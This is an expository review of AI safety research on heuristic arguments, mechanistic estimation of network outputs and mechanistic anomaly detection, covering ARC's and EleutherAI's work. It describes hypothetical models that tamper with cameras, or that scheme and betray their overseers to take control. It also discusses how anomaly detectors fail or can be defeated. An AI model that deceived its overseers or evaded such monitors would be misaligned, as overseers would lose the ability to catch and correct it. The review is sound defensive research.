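Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem when they estimated the total weight of all round trips that visit every point of a network once, where a trip's weight is the product of the weights of its links. One estimate used the average weight of the links leaving each point, another used the average weight of the links arriving, and the two could have opposite signs. They merged the estimates by assuming that whether a random set of links has one link leaving each point is independent of whether it has one arriving at each point. When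 a few links had most of the weight, the merged estimate was worse than the crudest one. The random sets often contained the same link twice, which breaks both conditions at once. Correcting for this typically improved the estimate a lot.

Refining an abstraction can make an estimate worse, even when the refinement is valid. If A, B and C are each +1 or −1 and we know nothing else, our estimate of their sum is 0. A proof that A = 1 raises the estimate to 1. If B and C both turn out to be −1, the true sum is −1, so the new estimate is further off than the old one. Christiano and colleagues expect this of any heuristic estimator.

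### When an argument explains

An estimate can be accurate without explaining anything. Suppose we run a circuit on 1,000 random inputs and it outputs 1 every time. This is strong evidence that it nearly always outputs 1, and Christiano and colleagues accept that it is more convincing than a heuristic estimate. But it doesn't show what in the circuit produces the result. We could run the same test on a cryptographically scrambled circuit, whereas an efficient proof would require unscrambling it. In their view, short, constructive proofs behave like explanations, and heuristic arguments can too, because this doesn't depend on certainty.

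Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the difference between sampling and mechanistic estimation with a function that equals +1 if a number has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The task is to estimate the function's average over the numbers up to 2³⁰ (about a billion). Suppose we check 1,000 numbers and get +1 for 600 of them and −1 for 400. Sampling gives an average of 0.2, on the assumption that the unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. A mechanistic estimate starts from 0, treats the values as unrelated, and adds only the checked numbers' contribution to the full average, which is 200/2³⁰, or about 0.0000002. If there is a real bias, the mechanistic estimate will not reflect it until someone finds the reason for it.

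This standard excludes the easiest way to build a probabilistic abstraction of a network, which is to run the network on D and record how often each abstract state follows another. In the same post, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) warns against concluding that two neurons are correlated because they were correlated on 100 samples. An abstraction with measured probabilities may predict the network's behaviour well, but to explain it by ARC's standard, the probabilities would have to come from the network's weights.

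A proof can also fail to explain the fact it proves. We can prove that a circuit with 20 input bits always outputs 1 by checking all 1,048,576 inputs, but if each output seems to be 1 by chance, the proof contains as many coincidences as the fact itself. Christiano and colleagues therefore treat explanation as a matter of degree. As a first attempt, they score an argument by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the fact, minus the argument's length. They don't think the exact formula is reasonable, because some steps in an argument are more surprising than others. In 2024, ARC developed the idea under the name "surprise accounting", which adds the surprise within the explanation to the surprise that remains once we accept it.

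A score like this could help us decide how complicated an abstraction may be. We would penalize the abstraction for the length of its map and its abstract step, and for the errors it leaves. Jenner's requirement of a minimal abstraction needs some way to weigh length against errors, and Sutter and colleagues found no principled one for causal abstraction. ARC's version would provide one only if somebody could define how surprising each part of an explanation is.

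Jason Gross and colleagues (2024) tested the link between length and understanding with real proofs in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest number in a short list, then used 102 computer-assisted proof strategies to derive guaranteed lower bounds on accuracy. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how a model worked, and more faithful explanations of the model gave tighter bounds. This supports Jenner's expectation that a short argument reflects a mechanism, though only for very simple models.

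Gross and colleagues also found that small, apparently unstructured errors added up and weakened the bounds. A proof has to allow for the worst case, in which 100 errors of size 1 all have the same sign and total 100. If we presume that their signs are independent, the typical total is about 10. A heuristic argument could therefore stay short in cases where a proof can't, but it wouldn't guarantee its conclusion.

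### Whether every coincidence has a short explanation

All this assumes that a short explanation exists. Jenner conjectured that if a short proof shows that two circuits always give the same output, it works by showing that they share a structure at some level of abstraction. He thought any precise version of this conjecture might well be false. He also noted that it resembles a conjecture in ARC's 2022 paper, that "everything happens for a reason".

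Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* makes this idea precise. It is based on the mathematician Timothy Gowers's proposal that apparently outrageous coincidences in mathematics have reasons. For example, if the digit 3 made up 11% of the digits of π, we would expect someone to be able to explain why.

ARC's version concerns reversible circuits, in which different inputs always give different outputs. A circuit C maps 3n bits to 3n bits. It has property P if no input that ends in n zeros gives an output that also ends in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If C behaved like a random shuffle, each of these would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of giving an output that also ends in ten zeros, so we would expect about 1,024 such inputs. The chance of none would be roughly e⁻¹⁰²⁴. Yet a circuit that flips every bit obviously has property P,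 because it turns the final zeros into ones.

The conjecture is that there is an efficient verifier, a program that takes a circuit and a short string of advice and accepts or rejects. For every circuit with property P, some advice makes the verifier accept, while for 99% of random circuits no advice does. "Efficient" and "short" mean that the running time and the length of the advice grow only polynomially with the circuit's size. If we replaced 99% with 100%, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, the claim that whenever the "yes" answers to a problem have short proofs, so do the "no" answers. Most complexity theorists believe that claim is false.

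The weaker requirement allows advice that makes P plausible without proving it. The Alignment Research Center describes a circuit that does nothing with its first n bits and has no visible structure in the other 2n. The chance of P for such a circuit rises to about 1/e, or 37%. The verifier would have to accept on this basis, even though many such circuits don't satisfy P.

The same example supports Jenner's idea, though ARC doesn't present it that way. Forgetting the first n bits is an exact abstraction, because the remaining bits never depend on them. Combined with the presumption that the rest of the circuit behaves randomly, this abstraction raises the estimated probability of P from almost zero to 37%. A single input that violates P would lower that estimate to zero, so the argument is defeasible even though the abstraction doesn't change.

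Evidence for the conjecture is thin. Eric Neyman of ARC reported that small reversible circuits with property P, generated in a way a commenter had suggested, had very obvious structure. Jacob Hilton, also of ARC, said that similar principles for counting triangles and other polygons in random graphs had turned out to be true, but that ARC concluded these settings were too simple to be interesting. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, under an extra assumption, a slightly weakened version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones, which makes the weakened version easier to refute.

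A proof of the conjecture would still not give Jenner what he needs, because the advice might have no natural interpretation as a description of the circuit's structure, as Alignment Research Center acknowledges. It more recently guesses that one should describe structure through compression, by finding a simple set in which the object looks like a typical member. An abstraction does something similar when it groups all states that differ only in irrelevant detail. But Alignment Research Center reports that it has no non-trivial case that it fully understands, and that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

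### Whether logic and statistics combine

The examples so far use logic to show that part of a circuit doesn't matter, and statistics to give a default for the rest. After about three months on a work trial at ARC, one researcher was convinced that no single formalism could cover both kinds of reasoning. He recalls in *Steelmanning heuristic arguments* that he thought examples like the twin primes only happened to involve both. He compares this to DNA, which interests both chemists and information theorists, though that doesn't mean a larger theory unites their fields.

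He partly changed his mind after the computer scientist Scott Aaronson explained the no-coincidence principle to him. A circuit might behave surprisingly for logical or statistical reasons. For example, one circuit might always output 0 because it searches for counterexamples to a true theorem. Another might almost never output a string of 100 zeros because part of it scrambles its input, which makes the chance about 2⁻¹⁰⁰. A full list of reasons needs both kinds, so he came to see a formalism that covers both as a sensible goal. He still thought ARC lacked results exciting enough to show that the field was productive.

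His retraction helps ARC more than it helps Jenner's argument from Curry–Howard, which supplies only the logical half. He kept two objections. The first is that some true statements have no proof, so a fully general principle will probably fail or be impossible to prove. The second is that cryptography can hide the reason for a circuit's behaviour from anyone without the key.

The second objection applies to abstractions. A scrambled network could have a simple abstraction that no efficient search of its weights would find. The Alignment Research Center hopes to avoid this by watching a network during training and recording each structure as it forms. Jenner's definition applies to a finished computation and doesn't use information about how it was produced.

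## Testing explanations by what they estimate and detect

We can judge a proposed explanation by how well it performs a task, even without an agreed definition of "explanation". Since 2024, ARC has mostly worked on predicting a network's average or rare outputs from its structure. Jenner and the AI research group EleutherAI turned to practical anomaly detectors, most of which look for unusual patterns in a network's activations.

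### Competing with random sampling

The obvious way to estimate a network's average output is to run it on random inputs. In 2025, ARC set out to find a better way. ARC's *Competing with sampling* says the motive is to prevent rare catastrophes. Suppose a program checks a model's outputs for catastrophes, and we learn from the structure of both that it raises an alarm only if three independent conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The chance of an alarm is then 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring this directly would take about 10¹⁸ samples, but about three million are enough to estimate the probability of each condition separately.

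ARC calls its conjecture the matching sampling principle. If V is the variance of the network's output, sampling with N runs has an expected squared error of V/N. For example, if the output is 0 or 1 equally often, V is 1/4, and 10,000 runs give a typical error of 0.005. According to the principle, every network architecture has an estimator G, and every network with that architecture has an explanation π, at most about as long as the network's list of weights. Given π, G should meet three conditions for every N:

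- It takes no longer than about N runs of the network.
- Its expected squared error is at most V/N.
- It is "mechanistic", so it works from the network's structure and doesn't extrapolate from samples.

As it stands, π could pass this test by stating the average output. ARC therefore splits the network's input into a context c and a remainder x. The explanation must be the same for all contexts, and G has to estimate the average over x for a random c:

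E_c[(G(π, c) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ E_c[Var_x M(c, x)] / N

Here M(c, x) is the network's output. If there are too many contexts to list an answer for each, a short explanation has to capture something the answers have in common. But ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so the standard still depends partly on judgement.

One of ARC's examples is a circuit that takes 100 bits and outputs 1 on about 49% of inputs, although a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 50%. Sampling needs about 10,000 runs to detect the difference. Suppose only the first 10 bits affect the output, and about 49% of their 1,024 possible values happen to give 1. The explanation then only needs to identify the 90 irrelevant bits, and G can get the exact average by running the circuit on 1,024 cases. If it had time for only 512 cases, it would estimate that half of the rest give 1, and its expected squared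 error would be about a quarter of that of sampling with 512 runs.

Forgetting the 90 bits is an abstraction in Jenner's sense, although ARC doesn't discuss his ideas here. This standard measures how useful that abstraction is. The black-box abstraction, by contrast, would save no computation.

### Rare outputs and random networks

ARC's first experiments, in 2024, concerned rare outputs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Language Model Outputs* studied small transformers that always output their top-ranked token. The task was to estimate how often a particular token is ranked first over a specified distribution of inputs, when this happens too rarely for ordinary sampling to work. One group of methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token and corrects the estimate for the bias this introduces. The other group fitted a distribution to the model's internal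 values and extrapolated to rare cases. Both beat ordinary sampling, but importance sampling did better, even though it explains less, because it finds examples of the behaviour without accounting for it. According to the talk *Low probability estimation*, the team then moved to theoretical work on simpler networks.

By the end of 2025, ARC had a method that matched sampling on a geometric problem equivalent to estimating how often a one-layer network with random weights outputs only zeros. The method takes the network's units one at a time and keeps a polynomial approximation of the condition that all units so far are zero. Variants worked for random logical formulas and for the permanent (a relative of the determinant) of random matrices with entries of 1 and −1.

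The main result so far is about multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), networks in which each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function to each entry of the result. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) gives algorithms and proofs for MLPs with random weights and normally distributed inputs. The algorithms refine cumulant propagation and work layer by layer, without running the network on any input.

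ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares mechanistic estimation algorithms with sampling. For a fixed depth and a suitable range of accuracies, the best algorithm is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In tests with four hidden layers of width 256, the best algorithms outperformed sampling at amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude, and sometimes needed less than a hundredth of the arithmetic operations for the same error. They did even better on rare events. N samples aren't enough to measure probabilities far below 1/N, but with the same amount of computation, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times lower than 1/N with an error of less than 30%.

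The algorithms' advantage over sampling is in the number of operations. They often take longer to run because ARC hasn't seriously tried to optimise them for hardware, and the compute they need grows faster with depth. ARC also trained one network to imitate another using the algorithms' estimates in place of samples, which worked but didn't outperform ordinary training.

These results test ARC's default assumptions more than its explanations. A network with random weights hasn't learned anything, so π is empty and gives G no information. Training can make specific higher-order correlations important, and the algorithms wouldn't track these by default. ARC expects π to identify them and hopes to update π after every training step. ARC has made partial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained output layer, where π is a list of coefficients that describe the function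 the network computes.

Since then, ARC has developed more general methods for averages of random products, and *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* has offered at least $100,000 in prizes for better estimates on random MLPs.

In the comments under Christiano's *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC says that it can't yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks, and that explaining the models in AlgZoo, one of which has only 432 parameters, would be a huge milestone. Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in August 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. He is fairly confident that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, but he thinks it more likely than not that finding explanations is much harder than training the network.

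### What remains of anomaly detection at ARC

MAD is still part of ARC's plans, but few people there are working on it. ARC would use it where a model is capable enough to fool the program that checks for catastrophes. ARC would explain why the checker usually finds nothing wrong, build a detector for cases where the checker finds nothing wrong for an unusual reason, and train the model to avoid both catastrophes and these anomalies.

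In June 2026, Michael Winer of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), writing in a personal capacity, listed mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional ingredient and said it was "mostly on the back burner". He said nobody had turned the hope behind it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Christiano wrote that ARC had done little recent work on training models according to the causes of what we observe, because finding any explanations at all was probably the bottleneck.

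Better estimates could do part of the same job without a definition of "mechanism". In the discussion under Christiano's post, ARC's side proposes estimating the probability that something would look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. The estimate should rise when a model starts to seize control, even if nobody has defined what a takeover looks like inside the network. But if the takeover is so thorough that an investigation would find nothing, detecting it again requires a way to refer to the causes of our observations.

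David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, came to doubt that MAD could work. He explained why in a series of posts that ARC recommends to readers who want to understand the objections to its plans. One of his objections is that a detector can't tell harmful novelty from harmless novelty. Suppose a robber attacks the vault with a swarm of tiny robots, and the AI defends the diamond with a swarm of its own. The diamond is safe, but nothing like this happened in the trusted data. Matolcsi doubted that any definition would count this as the usual reason for seeing a diamond and still count camera tampering as unusual. He feared false alarms whenever a robber brought a new type of drill, while others at ARC expected them only in more outlandish cases.

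ARC answered that half-finished tampering leaves contradictory evidence. If we remove half of an honest AI's actions, the robber may get the diamond, but the cameras will still agree. If we remove half of the actions of an AI that tampers with the cameras, one camera may show a diamond and another an empty vault. Matolcsi thought the idea clever but saw little connection to heuristic arguments. This test could also flag an honest AI. If a robber attacks the cameras and the AI defends them, removing half of the AI's actions leaves some cameras unprotected, and their images contradict those from the other cameras. ARC had no solution to this case.

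Matolcsi also questioned whether a scheming model acts for a new reason when it betrays its overseers. It behaved well in training to gain power, and it betrays them for the same purpose. Whether the reason is new depends on how much detail the explanation includes. "It does what gains power" covers both cases, but "it behaves well because it can't yet win" covers only the first. He saw no reason to think that any level of detail would catch the betrayal without too many false alarms. In Jenner's terms, this is the problem of choosing the right abstraction, though neither of them puts it this way.

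ARC had already tried an easier version, in which a slow, trusted model defines the right answer and the detector has to flag when a faster model departs from it. Matolcsi thought this would still require matching the parts of two very different computations. For example, a strong chess network often chooses the same move as a search of every possible game, but he couldn't imagine how the network's activations would correspond to steps of that search.

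In the comments under Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), one member of ARC listed false positives in MAD among the objections that seemed most important. In 2026, a researcher who had returned to ARC posted a longer reply to a different worry, that an explanation allowed to take some facts for granted might also take for granted that the model behaves well. Some facts, such as that "Obama" often follows "Barack", have no deeper explanation within the network. ARC's current view is that an explanation can take only facts about the data for granted, the simpler the better, and must derive everything else from the network's computation. "This model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so it wouldn't qualify. This restriction narrows what counts as an explanation but doesn't give a detector a way to identify which new mechanisms are harmless.

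### Jenner's empirical approach

Jenner returned to MAD in 2024 with an introduction that mostly set heuristic arguments aside. He defined the task by what the detector is given: a model, a set of trusted inputs, and possibly some untrusted inputs without labels. He imagined a network that first computes whether the diamond is safe, stolen, or stolen with a screen in front of the camera, and then predicts the image. Researchers who study the network only on trusted inputs would understand the parts that handle a safe diamond and ignore the part that handles screens. When a screen appears, the parts they understand no longer account for the output, so the input can be flagged as anomalous. This doesn't require knowing what those parts mean, so an algorithm could look for such a subcircuit without making it understandable to people.

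One of Jenner's proposed methods would search for a circuit that does well under causal scrubbing on trusted data, then flag inputs on which it does much worse. This resembles the detector that looks for consistency failures. He still considered abstractions a natural candidate for detection methods, but thought it would be difficult to decide which circuits to search and to search them efficiently. He doesn't seem to have explained publicly why he moved away from a general theory of abstractions.

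A commenter pointed out that the search might find the wrong mechanism. A network could predict what a human observer would believe, without using its own information about the diamond. On trusted data, both methods give the same answer. When tampering fools the human, the network still uses its usual mechanism, so the detector flags nothing. Jenner agreed that this was an important difficulty and that such cases need something extra. He thought MAD could still help where people can check the trusted examples with enough effort and the danger is a rare betrayal.

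To address the problem of the scheming model, Jenner proposed that the explanation should also account for why the model thinks an output serves its goals. That account would hopefully include the model's belief about whether it can take over, which changes when it attempts a coup.

### Outliers among activations

Another method that Jenner listed treats activations as points in space and looks for outliers. He called such methods arguably unprincipled but expected them to be strong baselines. The standard version works as follows:

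1. Run the model on every input in D and record the activations of one layer as a vector a(x).
2. Calculate the mean μ of these vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which contains the variance of each activation and the covariance of each pair.
3. For a new input x*, calculate the Mahalanobis distance √[(a(x*) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a(x*) − μ)].
4. Flag x* if the distance exceeds a threshold. One can also combine the scores of several layers.

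The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes the distance depend on how the activations normally vary together. Suppose two activations each have mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (2, 2) and (2, −2) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their Mahalanobis distances are about 2.1 and 8.9, because the two activations normally rise and fall together and at the second point one is high while the other is low.

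This detector models normal behaviour as a distribution of activations. It ignores how one activation produces the next and whether an activation affects the output. In the toy circuit d OR t, tampering (t = 1) occurs on only 0.1% of trusted inputs. If we record d and t, an input with t = 1 gets a distance of about 32, compared with about 3 for an input on which both are false. The detector therefore detects tampering even when the diamond is present, which ARC's test doesn't. But any other recorded variable that is true equally rarely would produce the same distance, even if the circuit never used it.

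### Quirky language models

EleutherAI tested such detectors on "quirky" language models, which it had trained to answer questions correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and to use an unreliable rule when the prompt mentions Bob. Bob's rule sometimes gives the right answer, so the output alone isn't enough to determine which method the model used. The detectors were trained on easy questions that mention Alice, then had to pick out the hard questions that mention Bob.

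The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that a random anomalous input gets a higher score than a random normal one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. In EleutherAI's first experiments, a simple detector averaged 0.95, but it could succeed just by detecting the name. EleutherAI then used many Alice-like and Bob-like names, and tested the detectors on names that weren't in the trusted data. On Mistral 7B, Mahalanobis distance then averaged 0.87. A method called quantum entropy, which EleutherAI credits to Jenner, reached 0.94, but it also uses the unlabelled test inputs to find directions in which they vary more than the trusted data. This makes it better suited to reviewing inputs later than to catching the first anomaly as it happens.

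Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, extended the tests to Llama 3.1 8B, a more capable model. On average, detectors did worse on it than on Mistral. Mahalanobis distance averaged 0.74 on Llama and 0.82 on Mistral. The average over all detectors also varied widely between tasks, as these examples show:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
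|---|---|---|
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.53 |

Some failures had causes other than the detectors themselves. On a few other tasks, Llama never learned to treat Alice and Bob differently, so there was nothing to detect. On the science questions, over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted data and over 99% were "false" in the test data, an extreme and unintended shift. But on city populations and sentiment, Llama did learn Bob's behaviour, and the detectors still did little better than chance.

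The successes are also hard to interpret, because Bob-like names and Bob's rule always appear together. On Mistral, Mahalanobis distance scored 0.83 on questions where Alice and Bob give the same answer, and 0.79 where they differ. The detector may be separating identical answers that the model reached in different ways, as MAD requires, or it may be responding to the type of name. Detectors also did well on modular addition with Mistral, although the model had barely learned to behave differently for Bob, which suggests that they were responding to the type of name.

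Johnston and colleagues also tested detectors based on causal effects. For each attention head, a component that moves information between positions in the text, they estimated how much replacing the head's output with its average would change the model's preference for "yes" over "no". Detectors that used these effects did worse overall than those that used activations. Their scores had a correlation of 0.60 with Mahalanobis distance, an activation-based method, while two other activation-based methods had correlations of 0.97 and 0.99 with it. In a number of cases, the effects gave a modest signal where activations gave none. This is some evidence that causal information adds something, but simply combining the two kinds of detector didn't improve the results.

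None of these detectors learns a simplified computation and checks whether the network follows it, so the experiments don't test Jenner's suggestion directly. Johnston and colleagues conclude that current methods may be good enough for low-stakes uses but probably not for high-stakes ones. Jenner and other co-authors also found that activation-based detectors can fail when someone deliberately tries to defeat them.
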